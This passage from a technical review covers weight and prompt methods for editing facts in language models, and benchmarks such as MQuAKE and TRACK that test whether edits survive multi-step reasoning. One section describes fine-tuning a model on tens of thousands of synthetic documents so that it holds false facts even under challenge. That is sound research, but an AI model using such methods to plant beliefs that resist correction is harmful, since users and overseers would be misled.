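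Ignorance about the sites doesn't fully explain this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site first, the ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with an established measure of reliability. The models then revised their answers more in line with their own ratings, but still far from consistently. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly reports that six models often noted in their reasoning that a source's statistics were fabricated but endorsed the source anyway.

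Some evidence suggests that training can narrow this gap. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) fine-tuned a model to use credibility labels attached to documents and built tests with outdated documents and misinformation. Someone else has to assign those labels, whereas *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge reliability itself. The model first reads only another system's record of past answers and summarises how reliable that system has been. It receives the current question and answers afterwards, so it can't base its judgement on whether it agrees with the latest answer.

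In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) provide the clearest measurements. The 13 models they tested generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source reversed the preference. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer probabilities when a claim appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference. It also worked for types of source that the training hadn't included.

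That training made an existing preference more stable, but Schuster and colleagues did not test whether the preference was right. They also used invented entities and multiple-choice questions, so the models had no parametric knowledge to override and no chain to follow. None of these studies trains a model to weigh a date or source at each hop of an edited chain. Until someone does, a maintainer who deploys a model trained like Reason-KE has to check edits before they enter the memory, because the training does not teach the model to reject them afterwards.

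## Changing the weights instead of the prompt

An edited fact in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Editing the weights is meant to make the model itself favour the new fact, such as "Angri" as the British capital, but in practice this moves the conflict inside the model. Most weight-editing methods add a strong new association without removing the old one, which can come back when the model reasons.

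### How ROME changes one association

ROME treats the feedforward network in one layer as a store of keys and values. When the model reads "United Kingdom", the first half of this network produces a vector $k$, the key, which identifies the subject. A weight matrix $W$ then turns the key into a value, $Wk$, which carries facts about the subject to later layers. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, describe the edit in three steps:

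1. ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$, averaged over several random opening phrases.
2. With the weights frozen, it searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The capital of the United Kingdom is" with "Angri".
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ while other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

The last step has an exact solution,

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

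where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any key $k$, the output therefore changes by

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The edited subject gets the whole change, because $\alpha(k_*) = 1$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had the same length, $\alpha(k)$ would be the cosine of the angle between $k$ and $k_*$, so a key at right angles to $k_*$ would get no change.

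This is why the edit leaves related facts unchanged. A sentence that starts with London produces London's key, so the model may still describe London as the British capital. Likewise, a sentence about Angri produces Angri's key, and the model still places the town in Italy. The calculation also doesn't include questions that lead to the United Kingdom indirectly, such as through a television show. MEMIT has the same limitation because it also fits statements of single facts.

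### Reasoning after an edit

*Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how such edits affect written reasoning. Its questions involve comparing, sorting or counting, such as which of two hockey teams has won more championships, and its edits change the supporting facts so that the answer changes. For Tülu, a seven-billion-parameter model, chain-of-thought accuracy was 31.3% when the new facts were in the prompt and 2.8% after they were edited in with MEMIT. The edited model's accuracy rose to 8.7% when it answered without reasoning.

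Many of the chains the model wrote after MEMIT edits made no sense, and Hua and colleagues concluded that the edits had damaged its basic ability to produce language. This fits MEMIT's last place in the comparison of reasoning plans. But the questions about superlatives needed about six edits each, so the number of edits may have caused much of the harm.

More recent results show that models can reason fluently and still fail to state the edited fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* tested whether Qwen3-32B could state edited facts both immediately and after reasoning. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME that adds a constraint to protect other knowledge. The table gives the percentage of edited facts that the model stated correctly.

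| Method | Realistic updates, immediate | Realistic updates, after reasoning | Counterfactual edits, immediate | Counterfactual edits, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 24.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 93.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 97.6 | 35.5 |

Each question asked only for the edited fact, so difficulty combining hops can't explain the drop. Implausibility can't be the main cause either, because the realistic updates, such as a new head of government with an invented name, survived reasoning less often than the counterfactual ones. A possible cause is that the subject's key depends on the surrounding text. A long trace mentions the subject in many contexts that the edit wasn't fitted to, and some of them may produce keys too far from $k_*$ to trigger the new value.

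### What remains of the old fact

ROME's search for $v_*$ makes the new object the most likely completion, but the edit still succeeds if the original answer, "London", drops only to second place. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* found that after ROME edits to GPT-J, the original answer was among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this residual knowledge pulls the model back to its old answers on multi-hop questions. To measure it, they take the logit $D_o$ of the old object and compare it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the logits at that point:

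$$RS = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

They call this the Retain Score. Suppose the logits average −1 with a standard deviation of 2. If "London" has a logit of 15 before the edit and 9 after it, its score falls from 8 to 5. The model now outputs "Angri", but the logit for "London" is still far above average.

They then edited GPT-J with ROME, added up the scores of the edited facts in each MQuAKE case, and grouped the cases by total. In cases with higher totals, the model gave more of the original answers and fewer correct ones. This fits the hypothesis, but the total also tends to grow with the number of edits, and cases with many edits may be harder for other reasons. An average per edit would have been a fairer measure.

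Their stronger evidence comes from removing the old fact. Their method, KELE, adds a penalty to the search for $v_*$:

$$L_e = \max(0,\; D_o - D_k),$$

where $D_k$ is the $k$-th highest logit. The penalty pushes "London" down only while it ranks near the top, because driving its probability towards zero could disturb the rest of the model.

When GPT-J wrote a chain of thought, KELE raised multi-hop accuracy from ROME's 27.5% to 43.2% and reduced how often the model gave the pre-edit answer from 28.7% to 19.5%. On GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, average accuracy over three kinds of prompt rose only from 10.3% to 12.0%. KELE did slightly more damage to neighbouring facts than ROME. On a separate test, GPT-J gave the right object the higher probability for 76.4% of these facts after KELE and 78.9% after ROME.

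Some of the gain on GPT-J may come from the choice of layer. KELE edited layer 12 for the multi-hop test, while ROME usually edits layer 5 in this model. As Zhang and colleagues strengthened the erasure, the model kept giving fewer original answers but no more correct ones, so suppressing "London" evidently doesn't teach it to continue from "Angri".

Old answers can also survive through factual shortcuts, which earlier work by Ju and colleagues found that models often learn in training and use. For instance, a model might link *American Ninja Warrior* directly to Washington without going through the show's country of origin. Editing the country would leave that link intact, even if the edit completely erased the old country.

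### Hopping too late

A model that answers a two-hop question without writing out intermediate steps must make both hops in a single pass through its layers. Earlier layers identify the intermediate entity, and later layers look up the next fact about it. Suppose an edit to the British capital is stored in layer 5, but the model doesn't identify the United Kingdom as the intermediate entity until layer 12. Layer 5 has already run by then, so the model can't use the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* calls this problem "hopping too late", a term from earlier work by Biran and colleagues.

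To test for it, the study edited different layers of GPT-J with ROME and asked two-hop questions that the model had to answer immediately. It also tried redundant editing, which writes the same fact into several layers. In the table, specificity, measured in a separate test, is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still gives the original object a higher probability than the new one. All figures are percentages.

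| Edited layers | Accuracy, edit in first hop | Accuracy, edit in second hop | Average accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

The single-layer results fit the explanation. Editing an early layer works better when the edited fact is used in the first hop, and editing a late layer works better when it is used in the second. Someone making an edit can't know which hop a future question will use the fact in.

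Another weakness of late edits is that they depend more on wording. The average similarity between the subject's keys in an original and a reworded prompt falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Under the simplified formula above, a reworded question would get about 80% of the change from an edit at layer 5 but only half from one at layer 25.

Writing the fact into six layers raised average accuracy by 15.5 points, but the whole gain came from second-hop edits. Accuracy on first-hop edits fell by five points. The gain may not reflect multi-step reasoning, because after a second-hop edit the edited object is also the final answer. In the study's example, an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the question is which country has the world's tallest building. A model that now outputs "Spain" whenever it is asked where a building is would answer correctly without identifying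 the Burj Khalifa.

The specificity score makes that a serious possibility. After six-layer edits, the model preferred the new object for 83% of neighbouring subjects, even though the new object didn't apply to them. Its accuracy also fell from 74.9% to 50.1% on the unedited first hop, while rising on the full question.

The same fault affects first-hop edits in the opposite way. The edited object is only an intermediate answer, but the model often gave it as the final one, like someone who names the prime minister when asked for the prime minister's spouse. With six edited layers, the model ranked the right answer first for 23 questions, and would have done so for 29 more if it hadn't ranked the intermediate answer higher. The model's text also became much more repetitive. Redundant editing is therefore hard to recommend, though its results are evidence that the position of an edit matters.

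Writing out the steps should avoid hopping too late, because once "United Kingdom" is in the text, the model can begin the next hop from its first layer. This did help GPT-J. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy after ROME edits was 7.5% with a bare question and 27.5% with a chain of thought. The large drops with Qwen3-32B must have another cause. A plausible one is that the old fact can resurface at many points during long reasoning.

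### Editing the link between two hops

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that carry an intermediate subject from one hop to the next. They divided the important neurons in the feedforward layers into two groups. Value neurons directly raise the answer's score. Query neurons respond to the intermediate subject and activate the value neurons, usually one or two layers later, though they may contain nothing about the answer themselves.

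They tested this in GPT-J by switching off 100 query neurons in layer 16 or layer 18. Performance on two-hop questions fell by 46% and 62% respectively. The number of active value neurons in the next few layers also fell, from 28 to 6, 16 to 4, and 33 to 7.

The ACE method edits both groups. It ranks the layers by the importance of their neurons, writes the new fact into the deeper value layers using multi-hop prompts, and then edits the query layers so that the intermediate subject leads to it. On MQuAKE cases that the unedited models could already answer, average accuracy was 46.5% for GPT-J and 58.2% for Qwen3-8B. Skipping the three most important query layers lowered it to 38.8% and 45.3%, and skipping two value layers lowered it further, to 34.0% and 34.7%.

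Yang and colleagues report that ACE beats PMET, an earlier locate-and-edit method, by 9.4 points on GPT-J and 37.5 on Qwen3-8B. But the strongest alternatives were MEMIT on GPT-J, which ACE beats by 7.9 points, and ROME on Qwen3-8B, which it beats by 29.5. When a case had only one edit, MEMIT beat ACE on GPT-J by 64.3% to 45.3%. ACE's advantage on that model comes from cases with several edits, where the other methods' scores drop sharply.

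The case for editing the link is stronger than the evidence for where it is. The paper places GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers. In Qwen3-8B, the important layers shifted with the subject of the question, which may be why methods with fixed editing positions did so badly on that model.

### Edited facts under challenge

In a derailed trace, the model writes its own challenge to the edit, so a natural test is to put a challenge in the prompt and see whether the edit survives. Ma and colleagues designed two such prompts in 2024, and Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used them on 120 edits in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. For the British capital, the first prompt would contain "Angri" followed by question marks, the objection "this contradicts my understanding", and a request for the correct answer. The second, harsher prompt contains the old fact, a statement agreeing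 with it, and an apology for the confusion, followed by another request for the answer.

The table shows how often each model gave the edited answer, as a percentage. In-context editing here means putting the new fact and 16 demonstrations in the prompt.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, no challenge | First prompt | Second prompt | Llama 2 7B, no challenge | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
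| ROME | 100 | 36 | 7 | 100 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 81 | 25 | 3 | 100 | 12 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning | 97 | 17 | 3 | 45 | 1 | 66 |
| In-context editing | 99 | 6 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| MEGA | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

Weight edits held up under challenge more often than facts in the prompt did, but seldom well enough to rely on. The scores may overstate how well the edits held up, because both challenge prompts contain the edited answer and a model can copy it. Copying would explain why fine-tuned Llama 2 gave the edited answer more often under the second challenge than with no challenge.

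Cao and colleagues propose MEGA, a method that leaves the weights unchanged. They compared edited and unedited models and found that attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, even when the edit had changed a feedforward layer. MEGA therefore acts on those layers as the model runs. A detector checks whether the prompt concerns the edited fact. If it does, a learned transformation moves the model's internal state towards the one that goes with the new answer.

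MEGA's near-perfect scores show that forcing an answer can overcome a challenge, but not that the model can reason with that answer. On Llama 2, MEGA correctly answered only 7% of questions that asked for a further fact about the new object, such as the profession of someone's newly assigned sibling. It correctly answered 25% of questions that reached the edited subject through another fact. ROME scored 20% and 4% on the same two tests.

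### Whether editing works through shortcuts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that weight editing often succeeds without changing what the model treats as true. Editing aims to produce a chosen output with the smallest possible change. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless alteration makes a network give a chosen wrong answer. An edit might likewise tie a name to a word and ignore the relation between them.

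Researchers tested nine editing methods with simple negation. One edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then had the edited model complete a sentence about what her native language is *not*. A model that had taken in the edit shouldn't answer "English", but edited models often did. After MEMIT applied MQuAKE edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of ordinary sentences and 60.0% of negated ones.

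The paper calls this a complete collapse on all four datasets, but by its own figures, MEMIT produced the new object in only 6.2% of negated sentences on one of them. The paper would also need to run the same test on facts the model learned in ordinary training before blaming the editing, because language models may handle negated sentences badly in general.

In a second test, which is closer to the problem of derailment, the model judged whether a statement of the edited fact was true or false. On MQuAKE edits to Qwen2.5-7B, eight of the nine methods scored between 12% and 17%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. After MEMIT's edits, the model produced the new object 69.9% of the time but judged the matching statement correctly only 14.9% of the time.

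So an edited model may complete "The capital of the United Kingdom is" with "Angri" but still answer no to "Is Angri the correct capital of the United Kingdom?" The second question derailed the reasoning in the running example, and editing the weights this way wouldn't have prevented that.

### Rewarding the model for using the edit

If an edit shows up in only one kind of sentence, further training might make the model use it more widely. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. It trains the particular facts into the model, whereas Reason-KE teaches a general skill of following supplied facts.

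In the first stage, the unedited model writes a chain of thought for a question, and the researchers replace the answer at the end with the new one. They then train selected feedforward layers on the result, limiting each step based on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability before the edit. In their preferred setting, training stops pushing up a token's probability once it reaches 1.6 times its original value.

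The second stage uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as CoT2Edit. The model earns a higher score for giving the new answer, using the right format, adding no extra material, and producing reasoning that agrees with the answer.

The first stage alone had almost no visible effect, but the second stage seems to depend on it. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 3.3% of questions when it wrote freely. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raised this to 67.1%. In a similar experiment on another dataset, reinforcement learning without any prior edit raised the score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model sometimes produces, and the first stage makes it produce the new answer occasionally.

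Removing parts of the reward brought back familiar failures. Without the reward for agreement, accuracy fell to 51.6%, and the model often gave the new answer and then immediately returned to the old one. Without the penalty for extra material, the model learned to state both the old and new facts, which still earned the reward.

Li and colleagues also tested multi-hop questions with one edit each. The model edited with EtCon answered 24.2% of two-hop questions and 33.3% of four-hop questions correctly, compared with 13.9% and 9.5% for AlphaEdit. The unedited model had answered 69.1% and 85.4% correctly with the original facts, so even with EtCon, the model lost most of its ability to complete these chains. EtCon rewards the model for stating the edited fact, and none of its training questions requires the model to use that fact in a further reasoning step.

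### Teaching a fact through stories and questions

The background-story study does train the model to continue from the edited fact. Its method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a short news story that explains the change. For an edit that makes T. S. Eliot the author of *The Witcher*, the story reports that the real author has admitted to finding a lost manuscript from the 1920s.
2. The model being edited writes questions that need the new fact halfway through. If the new chief executive of McDonald's is Robert Sterling, one question asks for the slogan of the company he leads.
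3. The model answers these questions with the story in its input. A copy of the model then learns to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

The original model is called the teacher and the copy the student. Training reduces the difference between their output distributions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big),$$

where $c$ is the story, $q$ the question and $r$ the response. The difference is zero when the student, without the story, responds exactly as the teacher does with it.

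The student can learn from the teacher's final answers alone or from its written reasoning as well. After training on answers alone for counterfactual edits, Qwen3-32B got 89.0% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions right when it answered immediately, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. Training on the reasoning as well raised its accuracy when reasoning first to 83.0%, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit. A good part of that gain came from multi-hop practice, since a version trained on reasoning about single facts reached only 60.8%.

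For realistic updates, training on answers alone worked better. When the model reasoned, it scored 94.4% after this training, and 89.8% if it had also learned from the teacher's reasoning. With no strong conflict to overcome, learning from the teacher's reasoning hurt somewhat, because the model sometimes repeated steps that didn't suit the new question.

The stories also mattered. When the teacher received a bare statement of the edit instead of a story, its reasoning included remarks such as "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it". A student trained on such text learns the doubt along with the fact and treats the fact as an assumption for one question. This is the clearest sign that the form of an edit can cause doubt, in training data as much as in prompts.

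The method moderately affected other knowledge. After training on reasoning about counterfactual edits, the model answered 87.1% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, down from 96.5%. It also applied some of the new facts where they didn't belong.

### Facts that withstand scrutiny

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, train a model on a large body of text in which the new fact is true. They first write several paragraphs describing a world where the fact is true, including its background and consequences. A language model turns this description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then add a marker to the start of each document and fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to mention the new fact when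 answering unrelated questions.

The long description also specifies what else should change, which a one-line edit leaves open. For example, if the edit is that James Watt created WALL-E, the documents could include who employed him.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 prompts, using 24 false facts. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the models used the fact without being asked about it, for instance when writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The models usually did with either the prompt or the documents, but mostly did not with AlphaEdit.

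Only the models trained on the documents usually kept the fact when challenged. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models with the fact in their prompt often gave it up, while some of those trained on the documents argued back with supporting details from the invented world.

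The same method also withstood longer reasoning in Qwen3-32B, when the researchers asked the model for up to 30 steps of thought before its answer. That result is an average over six facts of differing plausibility, so it is weak evidence about the least plausible ones.

The method's main limit was plausibility, since facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile and the model's internal representations of them differed from those of true statements. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Many edits in MQuAKE-CF, such as making Angri the capital of the United Kingdom, probably contradict basic knowledge in the same way. The method looks much more dependable for plausible edits, such as a real change of prime minister.

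This method is practical only for facts that matter a great deal, because it needs tens of thousands of documents and a round of fine-tuning, while ROME changes one matrix for each fact. Removing a fact is also harder than deleting a line from an edit memory. Both this method and the background-story method train a small add-on to the weights, which a maintainer can remove as a whole. But if one add-on holds many facts, removing a single fact means retraining the add-on.

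## Testing whether an edit survives reasoning

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from MQuAKE, and some of the errors they count come from faults in the benchmark. A different team from the one that built MQuAKE checked its questions and answers and found five kinds of fault (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*).

### Faults in MQuAKE

The most damaging fault appears when edits from different cases share one memory. One case asks who created the official language of the city where Housemarque has its headquarters. Housemarque is in Helsinki, where the official language is Finnish. An edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare. But an edit from another case changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. A model that used every relevant edit would answer "Tolkien" and be marked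 wrong. When the edits from all 3,000 cases in the usual subset are stored together, 998 cases have a conflict like this, so even a perfect method could score only about 67%.

Edits can also change the right answer to unedited questions. The edit in one case makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, but the answer key for an unedited case still lists Asia as the continent of his country of citizenship. With the edits from only 100 cases in memory, 2,013 of the 3,000 cases have answer keys that are outdated in this way. Most studies avoid this problem by testing only edited cases, but such tests can't show whether the edits spoil answers that should stay the same.

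The third fault is that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain, which causes errors that look just like edit skipping. For example, one chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three wordings ask only for Mohler's own religion. A model can answer without looking up the employer, so it misses any edit to the employer. The two remaining faults are rare: three cases give conflicting makers for the Ford Mustang (Nintendo or Fiat), and four cases are duplicates.

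Zhong, Lu and colleagues repaired these faults separately to measure their effect, and tested their own method, GWalk, which stores edits as triples and searches them by subject and relation. With Llama-3.1-8B and all the edits in memory, GWalk scored 39.6% on the original questions and 71.4% after the researchers removed the conflicts between edited cases.

That gain seems too large. The repair should affect only the 998 conflicting cases. To add 32 points from those cases alone, GWalk must have answered at least 95% of them correctly after the repair, compared with at most 59% of the rest. The repair may have made the conflicting cases easier in another way, for instance by removing distracting edits from the memory.

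Faults in a benchmark also hide differences between methods. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, MeLLo scored about 14% on both the original and the repaired questions, while GWalk's score rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. Errors in the answer key barely lower a weak method's score, because it would have failed most of those questions anyway.

### Corrected versions

Four corrected sets are in use:

| Version | Cases | Main repair | What remains |
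|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-2002 | 2,002 | Drops the 998 conflicting cases | Incomplete questions; conflicts with unedited cases |
| MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2 | 3,000 | Replaces conflicting edits and cases | 633 incomplete questions; conflicts with unedited cases |
| Remastered-CF-3K | 3,000 | Fixes all five faults, partly by masking | Works only for methods with an edit memory |
| Remastered-CF-6334 | 6,334 | Keeps only cases whose edits agree | 69% of cases have only two hops |

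Masking means that, for each question, a program hides any edit in the memory that belongs to another case and would change a hop the current case leaves alone. Weight editing can't use masking because all the edits are in the weights at once, so it needs the 6,334-case set. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) uses that set well. It inserts 100 edits and reports 85.0% accuracy on questions used in training and 75.0% on new questions that depend on the same edits. It also scores unedited questions separately, and reports that training on edited questions alone damaged the answers to unedited ones.

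CAPE-KG, the system in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, avoids conflicts by giving each case its own layer of edits. With Llama 2 7B, it scored 78.0% with one case edited and 78.4% with all of them edited. Because it never chooses between different cases' edits, the 78.4% isn't comparable with scores from methods that search a shared memory. The design suits users who each keep their own edits, but not a company that wants one set of updates to apply everywhere.

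None of these repairs addresses overlap between training and test questions. PokeMQA trained its detector on MQuAKE cases outside the 3,000-case subset, but the whole benchmark has only 37 relations. On the 6,334-case set with Vicuna-7B, PokeMQA scored 30.8% on edited cases in the training split and 3.3% on those in the test split. The test split is harder in general, since GWalk, which needs no training, also fell from 62.1% to 44.6%, but PokeMQA's drop is far steeper. IRAKE uses PokeMQA's detector, so its scores may benefit from the same overlap.

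### How three wordings inflate a score

Zhong and colleagues count a case as correct if a model answers any of its three wordings correctly, and Liu and colleagues still used this rule in 2025. If a model gets each wording right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it passes the case with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^3.$$

If a model has a $p = 0.4$ chance of answering each of three wordings correctly, and the answers are independent, its chance of getting at least one right is $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$. A method that gets most wordings wrong would therefore score 78%. If the model always gets all three wordings right or all three wrong, the score is 40%.

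Real methods fall in between. CHECK scored 30.9% on single wordings. If its errors had been independent, its score under the usual rule would have been 67.0%, but its developers reported 47.6%.

The rule also rewards inconsistency and can rank a worse method above a better one. Suppose one method answers 40% of cases correctly whatever the wording, while another has an independent 25% chance of getting each wording right. The second would get at least one of three wordings right in $1 - 0.75^3 = 57.8\%$ of cases, so it would score much higher. A user normally asks a question once, so the average over single wordings is more useful. The share of cases in which all three wordings succeed shows how much a method depends on wording.

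### What hop-wise accuracy adds

Hop-wise accuracy, which checks every intermediate answer as well as the final one, can change how methods compare. With Llama 2 7B and one case's edits in memory, MeLLo scored 33.6% on final answers but only 9.9% on hop-wise accuracy. KEDKG, a method that stores edits in a graph, scored 66.8% and 63.7%. MeLLo was therefore about half as accurate as KEDKG on final answers, but less than a sixth as accurate when the intermediate answers also had to be correct.

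Hop-wise accuracy excludes models that reason in free text, and it also requires the path to match the reference exactly. If a model uses the composer of *Danse Macabre* to find the country where the work originated, the path counts as wrong even when nobody has edited any of those facts.

### How TRACK works

TRACK, the benchmark Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, uses a language model as the judge, so it can score free text. It also tests what each model knows before supplying any facts.

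The benchmark has 500 questions in each of three domains. The Wikipedia questions follow chains of two to six facts from Wikidata as it stood in September 2025. The programming questions require particular functions from Python libraries, and a model may remember an outdated function instead. In the mathematics questions, the "facts" are steps of the solution, such as which operation eliminates a variable. Questions require an average of about four facts in the first two domains and five in mathematics.

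In the first stage, the model answers a separate question about each fact ten times. If its most frequent answer is correct, TRACK classes the fact as known, and otherwise as unknown. In the second stage, the model answers the full question twice, once without help and once with the unknown facts in the prompt. This second prompt also includes an instruction for the model to update its knowledge if the facts conflict with it, and a worked example of doing so.

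TRACK scores each response in three ways. Answer Pass requires a correct final answer. Full Knowledge Entailment requires the reasoning to support every necessary fact, as judged by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. If $K_q$ is the set of facts that question $q$ needs and $\hat{R}$ is the model's reasoning, then

$$\text{FKE} = \bigwedge_{k \in K_q} \mathbb{1}[\hat{R} \text{ entails } k].$$

Holistic Pass requires both. It is close to hop-wise accuracy but doesn't require subquestions in a fixed format. It can still fail a sound solution that uses different steps. Two language models checked a sample and judged the listed facts necessary in 88% of items, so a model loses credit on some questions for leaving out a fact it didn't need.

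### Results with the facts supplied

The table shows Holistic Pass on the Wikipedia questions, in per cent. "Own facts" are the facts the model lacked for the question being asked, and "pooled facts" are those it lacked across all 500 questions. "Long thinking" means extended reasoning before the answer. The last row uses GPT-4.1-mini for the ordinary runs and o4-mini, a reasoning model, for the long-thinking runs.

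| Model | No facts | Own facts | Own facts, long thinking | Pooled facts | Pooled facts, long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.9 | 1.1 | – | 0.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5.3 | 7.3 | – | 6.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | – | 14.2 | – |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 46.9 | 58.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 51.5 | 11.2 |
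| GPT-4.1-mini / o4-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 | 70.8 | 78.2 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 79 points from the same kind of help that gave the largest Llama model less than one point. Knowledge conflict probably doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3 8B, an earlier and smaller model, reached 85% on MQuAKE when RAE supplied the relevant edits, so Llama models can use facts in a prompt. The prompt format may have suited the Llama-3.2 models badly.

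Feng and colleagues' results offer little evidence that putting plain facts in the prompt harms a model, although the researchers emphasise that supplying facts can be worse than supplying none. With plain facts, the largest fall in Holistic Pass across all models and domains was 1.6 points, for Llama-3.2 1B on programming, which is within the margin of error. The clear losses came from adding long thinking or using MeLLo. MeLLo lowered Llama-3.2 11B's score on mathematics from 34.8% to 20.3%, but it changes the whole procedure, so the facts may not have caused that loss.

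The evidence that irrelevant facts lower scores is much stronger. All three Qwen models lost more than 20 points on the Wikipedia questions when given the pooled facts, while GPT-4.1-mini's score did not drop. MeLLo's score with Qwen-3 4B rose from 7.9% to 26.6%. The paper attributes this to explicit retrieval handling distractors better, but that would only explain why the score fell less, and it actually rose.

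### Whether longer thinking does the damage

The separate scores for answers and reasoning don't fit well with the idea that long reasoning leads a model away from facts it has just read, even though the Qwen results seem to show this effect and the amplification account of doubt predicts it. This table compares ordinary responses with long thinking when the model was given only the facts it lacked.

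| Domain and model | Answer Pass, ordinary → long (%) | Full Knowledge Entailment, ordinary → long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Qwen-3 1.7B | 90.9 → 51.2 | 87.2 → 6.2 |
| Wikipedia, Qwen-3 8B | 91.6 → 93.7 | 78.9 → 74.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen-3 1.7B | 57.6 → 75.6 | 66.8 → 19.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen-3 4B | 74.2 → 87.5 | 72.9 → 43.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen-3 8B | 87.0 → 82.2 | 71.8 → 81.7 |

In mathematics, the two smaller models got many more answers right after long thinking, but the judge accepted far less of their reasoning. Losing the facts should not improve the answers, so a likelier explanation is that these models worked through the problems in the thinking text and then wrote a short solution that left out steps. If the judge was given only the short solution, it would have marked the facts in those steps as missing.

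Some responses may also have been incomplete. The experiments cap each response at 8,192 tokens, which a small model can use up in long thinking. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the cap or contained no readable answer. Either truncation or derailment could explain much of the 40-point fall in Qwen-3 1.7B's answers on Wikipedia questions. For the pooled facts, the paper reports only Holistic Pass, so Qwen-3 8B's fall from 51.5% to 11.2% could come from worse answers or from reasoning that wasn't visible to the judge.

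The experiment also lacks a run with long thinking and no facts, so we can't tell whether long thinking makes Qwen worse at using new facts or lowers these scores whatever the prompt contains. o4-mini scored between 77.5% and 80.3% however many facts were in the prompt, which shows that a model can reason at length without its score depending much on the number of facts. Comparing it with GPT-4.1-mini doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning, because Feng and colleagues only infer that the two models have the same knowledge.

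### Direct failures and propagated errors

For responses to ordinary prompts that included the facts, Feng and colleagues also identified where each chain of reasoning first failed. They call the first required fact that the reasoning doesn't support a direct failure, and any later unsupported fact a propagated error. Averaged over all models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of facts and propagated errors made up 7.6% to 32.2%, depending on the domain.

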